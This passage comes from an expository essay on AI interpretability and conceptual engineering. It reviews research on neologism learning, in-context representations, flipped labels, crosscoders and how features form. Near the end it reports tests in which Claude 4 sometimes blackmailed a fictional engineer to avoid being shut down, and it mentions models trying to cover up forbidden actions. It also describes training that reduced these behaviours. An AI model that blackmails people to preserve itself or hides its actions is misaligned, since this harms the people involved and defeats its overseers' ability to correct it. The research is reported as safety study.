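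Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used the same method on another model, Mistral 7B, where the new embedding has 4,096 numbers. They write the loss as two terms, which amount to

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − log σ(βΔ_c)

Δ_c is the log probability of the chosen answer minus its log probability in the original model, and Δ_r is the same difference for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The first term rewards the model for favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one, and the second stops it from doing so by making both answers less probable.

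Because the other weights don't change, the new word can only use abilities the model already has. Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the word meant, which they call self-verbalization. In one version they asked for synonyms. In another they asked it twelve questions, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed Gemma's answers into one long instruction. Gemma described a word trained on wrong answers as producing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no descriptions of the word.

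Such a description could be made up, so they checked it by plug-in evaluation, putting the description in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how much of the same behaviour it caused. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that the description closes. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. Asking for a "statement answer" cut the average to 7.0, which closes 35.9 sentences of that gap, or 86%.

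| Behaviour the word was trained on | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |
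| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, but this was partly due to Gemini. Gemma's answers to the questionnaire often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it, and Gemini could have copied what they displayed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

Hewitt and colleagues' most striking result came from an earlier, informal test of a new word for one-sentence answers. Gemma listed "lack" as one of the word's synonyms, and when the researchers asked it for a "lack answer", its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash had never been given the new word, but its median also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they cause similar behaviour in models but look unrelated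 to people.

### A different scheme or odd associations

The machine-only synonyms look much more like odd associations than signs of a different conceptual scheme. Gemma's full answer about "lack" began with the false claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". An English speaker given that meaning would also offer "lack", "absence" and "void" as synonyms. A request for a "lack answer" might also understandably produce a short one.

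Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the words the researchers started with. The new word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate answer", without the new word, closed 27% of the gap. The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", which was also its best synonym. So the lists may partly reflect the starting embeddings and the effects that ordinary adjectives have on a small model.

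Later experiments also suggest caution about what these new words mean. On Mistral, Park and colleagues got ordinary synonyms for them, such as "childlike" for answers aimed at children and "brief" for short ones. The model also coined "Poornessily" when describing the first word, which they attributed to confusion because the model had hardly ever seen the new word in an answer. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words on two small Qwen models and tested whether the models could recognise the concept in an answer and compare two answers by it. Words trained through direct questions about the concept nearly always passed, but words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~new answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases, so a word can evidently steer a model's answers without naming anything.

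Africa and Holmes also compared the internal states produced by a new word with those produced by ordinary typed prompts. In two of three larger models, the trained word's states were close to those of some ordinary prompts while the rest of the model was frozen, but further fine-tuning moved them away from those of all the roughly 1,040 prompts tested. Yet the word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports, which is easy to describe. A state that no tested prompt can reproduce may therefore still have a plain English translation.

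More fundamentally, the researchers chose most of the concepts in these experiments and stated them in English, so the results can't show that a model has concepts English lacks. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to showing this with a word they trained on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. People can define this concept in a sentence but probably couldn't apply it by reading the answers, so they are in the same position as with "gloobish" and the red light.

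Better evidence of a different scheme would be a group of categories that support one another. If "lack" belonged to such a group, Gemma should treat "a lengthy lack answer" as a contradiction, recognise lack answers written by others, and draw conclusions from the word that people could confirm but not anticipate. AlphaZero's chess concepts are a more promising case, since they helped the program win and had no human names, but grandmasters who already shared the board, the rules and the aim of the game with it were able to learn them. That is the kind of difference Davidson thought people could make sense of, and an example of what Cappelen and Dever call integration. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translating latents does not guarantee that translation will work in general, because it covers only natural latents in models that make the same predictions.

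### Holding an untranslated category to account

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage. A neural network gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses the loan. Lucie wants to know what the number means, why it means that, and which meaningful facts about her led to it. She asks whether the cause was her low income, some late payments in her twenties, or the fans of French film she follows online. The bank can show her every calculation in the network, but this doesn't answer that last question.

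Suppose the bank refused Lucie a loan because of a category with no translation. It could tell her that she is gloobish and define the word as whatever the network detects. She would have a label for the reason but couldn't dispute it by arguing that she isn't gloobish, that being gloobish has nothing to do with repaying a loan, or that the bank had lent money to other gloobish people. As Cappelen and Dever point out, European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, and this definition would hardly provide it.

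An approximate translation can be enough. If the bank described the category as "people whose spending changes suddenly after they move house", Lucie could object that she hasn't moved, provided that the bank had checked how often the description and the category disagree. If no short description comes close, the bank's staff might still learn the category from examples, as the grandmasters did, and find out what follows from it. They could then defend it or stop using it, whether or not the network could do either. If the staff don't learn it either, the bank could still publish how often gloobish applicants fail to repay. Lucie could check those figures, but she couldn't learn from them what she would have to disprove.

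## Whether a model can change its concepts while in use

When a prompt tells a language model to count whales as fish, the model's weights stay the same, so the instruction can only affect its activations. Churchland would have expected the model to apply its existing concepts to new material without rearranging them. To test whether a prompt can also rearrange a model's concepts, researchers have given models familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements and measured the resulting activations.

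### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program then took a random walk over the grid, moving at each step to a neighbouring word (directly above, below, left or right). The list of words it reached was the whole prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, had to predict the next word, and its score was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. What the model had already learned about the words could not help it, because the layout was arbitrary.

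To see whether the activations came to reflect the grid, the researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy. This is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the average activations for two neighbouring words, and the sum counts each pair of neighbours once. (Park and colleagues' formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every total.) The energy is low when words that are close on the grid have similar activations.

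Suppose a walk moves along a line of three words in the order whale, tuna, cow, so the tuna is next to both of the others. In the toy whale space, before any stretching, the whale is at (1, 1), the tuna at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1). Suppose the prompt then moves the tuna to (0, 1), halfway between the whale and the cow.

| Pair | Neighbours on the line? | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
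|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and tuna | yes | 4 | 1 |
| Tuna and cow | yes | 8 | 1 |
| Whale and cow | no | 4 | 4 |

The energy falls from 12 to 2. It would also fall if all three words moved closer together, and it would be zero if they landed on the same point. Researchers therefore often divide it by the total for all pairs, whether or not they are neighbours. This gives 12/16, or 0.75, before the move and 2/6, or 0.33, after it.

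With a short prompt, Llama's activations for the 16 words showed no sign of the grid. After a long walk, the activations in a late layer formed a recognisable grid when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation. The grid was slightly wider in the middle because the walk passed through the central words more often. When the words lay on a ring instead, the activations for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring in a late layer.

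Accuracy rose slowly until the prompt reached a certain length, then much faster. Larger grids needed longer prompts before the fast rise began. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the fast rise, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model works out the structure and then uses it to predict. To check this, they shifted the current word's activation along the two main directions to another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift.

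Park and colleagues connect their results with theories in which a word's meaning depends on its role in thought. Brandom's is one such theory. "Apple" acquires a new role in these prompts, but a very limited one, since the model learns only which words it appears next to.

### The days of the week in a new order

Unlike the 16 words in the grid, the days of the week already have an order, and language models arrange them in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring, in which Monday might be next to Thursday, and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. At first the model predicted days according to the usual order. It soon stopped, and with more examples it gradually shifted to the new order.

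The activations changed less than the predictions did. The first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy fell. The new order therefore accounted for less of the variation between days than the old one, but the model didn't necessarily use it less, since by the end its predictions followed the shuffled ring. Similarly, a person can follow a work rota that runs from Monday to Thursday to Tuesday without forgetting the ordinary week.

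### Copying or working out the structure

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Andy Arditi described a simpler mechanism that could produce both the predictions and the grid. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so a model can predict well by repeating word pairs that appeared earlier. If "bird" came after "apple" before, the model can expect "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Language models can do this with a well-known mechanism called an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activation. Induction heads then find earlier appearances of the current word and retrieve the words that followed.

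Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut Llama's accuracy on the grid from about 90% to 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. These experiments show that Llama depends on an induction circuit. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy didn't rise as they calculated it would for a model that recalls a word after seeing it once or twice, but a real induction circuit need not recall perfectly.

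Arditi thinks the grid in the activations is a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix each word with the word before it. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour. In the toy whale space, adding to each word the average of its neighbours on the line moves the whale to (2, 0), the tuna to (1, 0) and the cow to (0, 0). Mixing neighbours alone has put the three words on a straight line in the right order and lowered the energy from 12 to 2. When Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, a clear grid appeared. Removing the previous-token heads from Llama destroyed the grid, while removing the induction heads did not, as this explanation predicts. Arditi concedes that it doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt.

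Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), tested whether Llama uses the grid or only produces it as a by-product. Removing the three directions that held most of the grid lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions made no difference. With the 32 strongest copying heads already switched off, removing the grid lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, which is close to chance. So Llama uses the information in those directions, but that could simply be the copied information about neighbours.

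A prompt can also describe two arrangements. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama prompts that switched back and forth between a grid and a ring made from the same 16 words. When each arrangement supplied half of the prompt, both appeared in Llama's activations, in directions at right angles to each other. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended the two.

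Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the activation for the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the model's preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because those neighbours had probably followed the word many times in the grid prompt, and a late activation may already contain the copied prediction. They conclude that copying and inference operate in parallel.

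The best evidence against pure copying comes from *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each of the grid's 16 places stood for a category, such as animals, food or transport, and each category had four words. Whenever the walk reached a place, the prompt showed one of its four words at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words out of the prompt, so that, for example, "horse" might never come right before "bread" even though other animals came right before other foods. After the first word of a withheld pair, the language model Gemma 2 27B still rated the second as more likely to come next than words from places that weren't neighbours.

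Gemma can't have copied pairs that never appeared. But the words in each place were already similar in meaning, so it could have succeeded by learning that foods come after animals. In that case it rearranged its existing categories and didn't need new ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how sharply the path of the activations bends from one word to the next. In the grid tasks, the path became straighter and predictions improved as the prompt got longer. In question-and-answer prompts, such as a series of countries and their capitals, the path through the answers didn't become straighter even when the model got them right. The researchers concluded that models adapt to different prompts in different ways. They didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't say whether straighter paths cause better predictions. But because the results differed between types of prompt, findings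 from random walks may not apply when a user redefines "fish" in a sentence.

Copying probably explains most of the model's performance on the basic grid. A model that has only learned which words follow "apple" has hardly changed its concept of an apple, even if its activations are neatly arranged.

### Representations that models hardly use

If the model could use a new concept for something other than continuing the walk, that would be better evidence that it had formed one. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert in a task if researchers can read it from the activations but it doesn't affect the model's answer.

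Their simplest test changed only where the walk appeared. Four open models, three of them versions of Gemma 3, reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it began their own reply. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although their activations reflected the layout just as well.

A harder test required the models to use the layout for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. On four-by-four grids, the open models were right about 40% of the time. They did no better when the rule paired each word with the one directly below it, where picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score about 30%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's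 coordinates, which suggests that the rule wasn't the main obstacle and that they could use a layout written in the prompt much better than the one in their activations.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates, and it could often tell that a walk came from a four-by-four grid. These models date from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so their failures are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

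The prompts also caused part of the difficulty. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) added complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own arrangement of words, a walk over it, some pairs that illustrated the rule "two steps to the right", and a correct answer. The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, and they helped even when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question.

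The worked examples didn't make the representation of the grid more accurate, but they moved it into different directions in the activation space. The researchers then erased the grid from the activations and measured how much more damage this did than erasing random directions. The extra damage was greater when the prompt contained worked examples, so the models were making more use of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues describe this use as partial and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts, such as ruling out certain words.

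Brandom would care more about what a model can infer than about the shape of its activations. Someone who knows that "bird" is next to "apple" but can't work out which word is two steps away has memorised some pairs and has no concept of a position on the grid. The open models were close to having only memorised pairs when they were given no worked examples, but they could infer somewhat more when they were given some.

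### Flipped labels and redefined words

The words on the grids kept their usual meanings, which were irrelevant. In other experiments, a word's new use contradicted its old one. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, up to eight examples with the labels swapped. Favourable film reviews, for instance, were labelled NEG and hostile ones POS.

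After eight such examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label to 52.6% of the new reviews in one collection and 51.6% in another. It had classified over 90% of them correctly with no examples. It would have given the flipped label to about 10% of the reviews if it had ignored the flipped examples, and to about 90% if it had learned to apply the new rule as well as it had applied the old one. Eight examples therefore disrupted its use of the old rule without teaching it to apply the new one reliably.

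Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that small models cannot override the meanings of labels at all, based on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so even a model that had learned the new rule perfectly would score zero. The prompts also kept the ordinary instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG. A person who saw that instruction above eight wrong labels might reasonably think the labels were mistakes.

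Size makes a difference. As Krishna Kumar notes, Jerry Wei and colleagues had found in 2023 that the large models of the time could learn flipped labels when smaller ones couldn't. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a mechanism that may explain this, mainly by studying three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They began with invented labels, such as "bar" for a bad restaurant meal and "foo" for a pleasant evening:

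1. As the model reads an example, heads in its middle layers attach the class of the sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, to the label that follows it.
2. When a new sentence arrives, heads in later layers compare its class with the stored ones.
3. They copy out the label attached to the matching class.

When the labels are ordinary words, this machinery still pushes the model towards the label used in the examples, but other parts of the network push it towards the label whose usual meaning fits. These pushes conflict when the labels are flipped, which could explain why Llama's answers were split almost evenly. Gao and Gao also compared models from one family, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and found that the heads that counteract the usual meaning had a stronger effect in the models that followed flipped labels better.

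This mechanism also limits what a flipped label can show about concepts. The class comes from the sentence, and the examples only change which word goes with it. A model that learned to answer NEG for every favourable review would still divide the reviews into the same two groups, so it would have exchanged two names and kept both concepts. (Fine-tuning is much better than prompting at teaching a flipped rule, according to *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025).)

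Even when a model follows a new definition, the old meaning can still affect it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". For comparison, Wang gave the same definition to words with no strong link to either answer, such as "class".

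When "doctor" was redefined, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct clearly followed the new definition, giving "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". With a neutral word in place of "doctor", the ratio was typically about 17 million, which suggests that the usual meaning of "doctor" still interfered. All 11 open models that Wang tested showed some interference of this kind on average. It tended to be smaller in larger models, and for most kinds of redefinition it was greater when the word's usual association was stronger.

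People also experience this kind of interference in the Stroop test, and nobody concludes that they misunderstood the instructions. Wang's results show only that the old meaning was still active, not that the models lacked the new one.

### A revised concept or a temporary code

The models in these experiments seem to have acquired a temporary code rather than a revised concept. A person who discovers that whales aren't fish revises her concept, so she stops inferring that they have gills. If she agrees to call them fish on a licensing form, she only adds a rule for filling in the form. The changes in the models look much more like that rule. Llama kept representing the ordinary week while it followed the shuffled one, and "hospital" still competed with "forest" in models that had accepted the new definition. The open models represented grids that they could barely use.

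A temporary code can be what people want, since a fishery has no reason to remove anatomical information from a model. But the models in these experiments didn't choose the new code in Carnap's sense, because the prompt required it and included no alternative.

A change that ends with the conversation can still be a revision. Someone with severe amnesia might be persuaded that whales aren't fish and forget it within the hour, but for that hour she would have changed her mind. How widely the change affects the model's other judgments matters more than how long it lasts. If a user persuades a model to reclassify whales, the model should also reclassify porpoises and withdraw any conclusions that depended on the old classification. The experiments with grids, labels and glossaries can't show whether models do this, because they gave the models new patterns to follow but no indication that the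 old ones were wrong.

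## What developers and training decide about a model's concepts

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a lasting change in its concepts has to come from training. Developers choose the training data, network design and loss, and can usually explain those choices, but they don't pick the individual concepts that result, and some of those concepts surprise them.

### From data to architecture

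The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, chose to train it on many languages, but they didn't decide which languages would share concepts. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for the features that mattered most when a version of BLOOM matched verbs to their subjects. Early in training, some features worked in only one language, such as one for the main verb of an English sentence. Others already worked across languages, including a feature for bosses that responded to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". By the end, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their important features, while most of what Hindi shared with other languages concerned punctuation and brackets. The researchers suggest that the European languages came to share features because they have a common script and fairly predictable rules of agreement.

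Labels set the categories developers grade a model on, though the model can also learn others, as BioCLIP 2 did with freshwater fish. But if a fishery's labels put whales and tuna in one class, an image model that learns only from those labels gets no reward for telling the two apart.

Language models receive text as tokens, which can be smaller than words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text, and developers usually build it before training starts. Many use byte-pair encoding, which begins with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

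In an invented text, "fish" occurs 10 times, "whale" 6 times, and "swordfish" and "jellyfish" twice each. The pairs f–i, i–s and s–h each occur 14 times, so the first three merges produce "fish". The next four produce "whale", whose pairs occur 6 times each. The pairs found only in "swordfish" or "jellyfish" occur twice each, so they are merged last.

| Merges | "whale" | "swordfish" | "jellyfish" |
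|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w, h, a, l, e | s, w, o, r, d, f, i, s, h | j, e, l, l, y, f, i, s, h |
| 7 | whale | s, w, o, r, d, fish | j, e, l, l, y, fish |
| 17 | whale | swordfish | jellyfish |

After 7 merges, "swordfish" and "jellyfish" end in the same token and so share that token's starting vector, although a jellyfish is not a fish. After 17 merges, each word has its own vector, and nothing in the input shows that the two words have letters in common. Developers choose the number of merges to keep texts short without making the vocabulary too large, and whether "jellyfish" starts out close to words for fish is a side effect of that choice.

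Training can correct such accidents, though not always completely. In Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found an early feature for the token "man" that was active for both men and "manned aircraft". After 4 billion tokens of training, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", whatever their spelling. The "man" feature hardly affected subject–verb agreement at that stage, but by the end of training its effect was almost as large as it had been at the start.

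The usual training objective rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the actual next token, and gives no credit for other tokens with a similar meaning. If the next word is "mum", a model that ranked "mother" highest incurs the same loss as one that ranked "harpoon" highest, provided both gave "mum" the same probability. The objective therefore pushes a model to learn differences of dialect and style as well as differences between things, and developers don't specify how much of each it should learn.

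Developers set the width of each layer largely according to their budget. A layer of Pythia-160M is 768 numbers wide, but *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its layers with 98,304 features. At most 768 features can point at right angles to one another in a layer of that width, so some must interfere with others, and training determines which ones overlap.

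### Whether training is a kind of conceptual engineering

Developers make all these decisions, but a network's concepts form mostly through the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that a network learns its representations in "a process of automated Conceptual Engineering", borrowing the term for the deliberate improvement of concepts. They think of networks as grown rather than built. Training data reflects regularities in the world, and a network can handle new cases to the extent that it has captured those regularities instead of memorising examples.

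Training a model is somewhat like choosing a framework in Carnap's sense. Carnap judged frameworks partly by how fruitful they were, and a loss function similarly favors representations that help the model predict. Training strengthens useful distinctions and weakens useless ones, using far more cases than a committee could consider.

A conceptual engineer compares alternative concepts and can explain what is wrong with the ones she rejects, whereas a training algorithm only makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss. If a model ends up representing whales as closer to cows than to tuna, the algorithm never compared that arrangement with the alternative. It also can't assess whether the loss is the right objective, while the astronomers who redefined "planet" could argue about what a definition was for.

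Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model's internal mechanisms contain the reason for each prediction, so they could reply that the reasons are in the finished network. But "reason" here means something like "cause". Tracing the features that led a network to class a jellyfish as a fish would explain the error without giving anyone grounds to accept it. Likewise, a concept's contribution to lowering the loss explains why the network has it, but justifies the concept only if lowering that loss on that data was a good aim. The people who chose the loss and data have to argue that it was.

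Selective breeding seems a closer comparison. A breeder who selects greyhounds for speed has a reason for wanting fast dogs, but she gets whatever anatomy makes them fast, along with traits she never considered.

### When concepts form

Researchers can study how concepts develop by comparing snapshots, copies of a model that its developers saved at different points in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that matching features across snapshots is error-prone because separate sparse autoencoders learn partly different features.

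A crosscoder fits one list of features to all the snapshots at once. For a given input, let aₜ be the activation in snapshot t. The crosscoder combines the activations from every snapshot into a single set of feature strengths:

f = σ(W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + b)

Here σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each snapshot's activation from the shared strengths, but with directions that belong to that snapshot alone:

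âₜ = f₁d₁ₜ + f₂d₂ₜ + … + cₜ

If a feature doesn't exist yet in an early snapshot, training shrinks its vector there to almost zero length. Changes in the vector's length across snapshots therefore show when the feature appears or fades, and changes in its angle show whether the model has begun to represent the feature in a different direction.

Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-6.9B, from before training to step 143,000. Some features, including ones for specific tokens, were present in the random starting weights and later decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Once formed, new features usually lasted. Their directions changed drastically around step 1,000 and only gradually after that.

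More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31, in a sample of 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity). For example, in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". For such sentences, Pythia-160M developed features for plural nouns before features that marked the end of phrases like "near the desk".

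Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, make a stronger claim, that a small group of early features supports much of what comes later. They trained separate autoencoders at seven points in training and matched features by the words that activated them. In Pythia-160M, 51 features were stable in at least four of the six snapshots after training began. Of these, 37 were already present at step 1,000, when the model still predicted text poorly. The researchers then removed whole groups of features and measured how much the model's loss rose:

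| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| A similar number of equally general but less persistent features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| A similar number of narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the smaller model, the margins of error for the first two groups overlap. In the larger model, persistent features had a clear advantage, but narrow features also mattered more than the general, less persistent ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple hierarchy. The early start is also partly due to the definition, because a feature that first appeared after step 40,000 couldn't be in four of the six snapshots.

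Features that form early can still change a great deal. When Stecher and colleagues restored the persistent features to their directions at step 1,000, the loss rose about as much as when they removed the features. Training may settle what these features respond to in its first 1% and how they influence predictions over the remainder. The features that contributed most to the model's predictions tracked boundaries between bytes, the small units in which computers store text, rather than concepts like "whale".

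New features can appear after a model's test scores stop improving, so a developer who tracks only the scores can miss them. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues found that features for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", became important to the task only later.

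### How many concepts chat training adds

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has most of its features, so it could add new concepts or put existing ones to new uses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using crosscoders with 73,728 features. The standard crosscoder design identified 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model, while an improved design identified 134, or about 0.2% of the total.

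Most of the difference came from errors in the standard design, which adds a penalty for each feature equal to its strength multiplied by the total length of its directions. Suppose both models have a feature for refusals, with a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each. The crosscoder can list it once, for a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, or twice, as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, for a penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. Since the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may split a shared concept in two. The improved design limits the number of active features, which favours listing the concept once.

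Minder and colleagues checked each supposedly new feature by measuring how strongly its direction was present in both models' activations. By this test, 67% of the standard crosscoder's chat-only features were false, compared with one of the improved design's 134. The improved design also found 97 chat-only features in Llama 3.1 8B and 17 in Llama 3.2 1B. It found none when the researchers compared two existing models with versions further trained in medicine or reasoning.

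Gemma's chat-only features included several for different kinds of refusal, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The refusal features also affected behaviour. When the researchers strengthened one for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model began by declining to give instructions.

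The 0.2% figure probably understates what chat training changed. About 11,000 other features were clearly stronger in one model but not exclusive to it. Minder and colleagues used all the crosscoder's features to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. This closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses, so the features miss much of the difference. They also can't tell whether a chat-only feature is a new concept or an old one now active in different places. Still, the results fit earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model has already learned.

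### How far alignment training carries over

Fine-tuning can change much of a model's behaviour without adding many features. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used software tools.

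Kutasov and colleagues think that the model mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. They cite as evidence that it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, Claude put its situation in a category that no developer had chosen for it.

They then tried different additions to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of test:

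| Added training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with such reasoning (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice examples were much less like the tests, because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. A model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases close to the tests was less reliable. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

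The quality of the reasoning mattered most. Claude produced the advice by revising each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also reports that alignment training generalises better when a model has first learned the content of its specification, a document describing its intended behaviour.

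These results partly answer the objection that optimisation gives no reasons, because developers can put reasons into the data. The algorithm still treats them as text to predict, but a model that learns to predict good reasoning seems to behave better in situations the text doesn't cover. The experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show which concepts changed. The model may have acquired a broader concept of wrongdoing, or only a stronger habit of acting like the thoughtful adviser in the examples.

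Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic now helps trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions, after it has happened.

### Designing concepts in advance

Developers could build concepts into a model instead of looking for them after training. Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that developers should treat concepts as a basic design decision, like the choice of tokenizer. The concepts can come from the model's own representations or from an outside source, such as a human-written ontology. Developers can build them in through the objective, the architecture or the way the model generates text.

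Changing the training objective takes fairly little effort. Developers can group expressions with the same meaning, so that a model gets credit for predicting "mother" when the text says "mum". According to Shani, this has made models more robust and brought them closer to human judgements, but it leaves the network as hard to inspect as before.

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues described in 2020, first predicts a list of concepts and then works out its answer from those predictions. In the version most like a written ontology, people choose the list. A bottleneck for sea animals might include "has fins", "breathes air" and "suckles its young". If the network wrongly predicts that a whale doesn't breathe air, a biologist can correct that one entry, which can change the final answer. People can therefore inspect and correct some of how the model reaches its answer,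 as they can with a rule base, while the network still learns from pictures.

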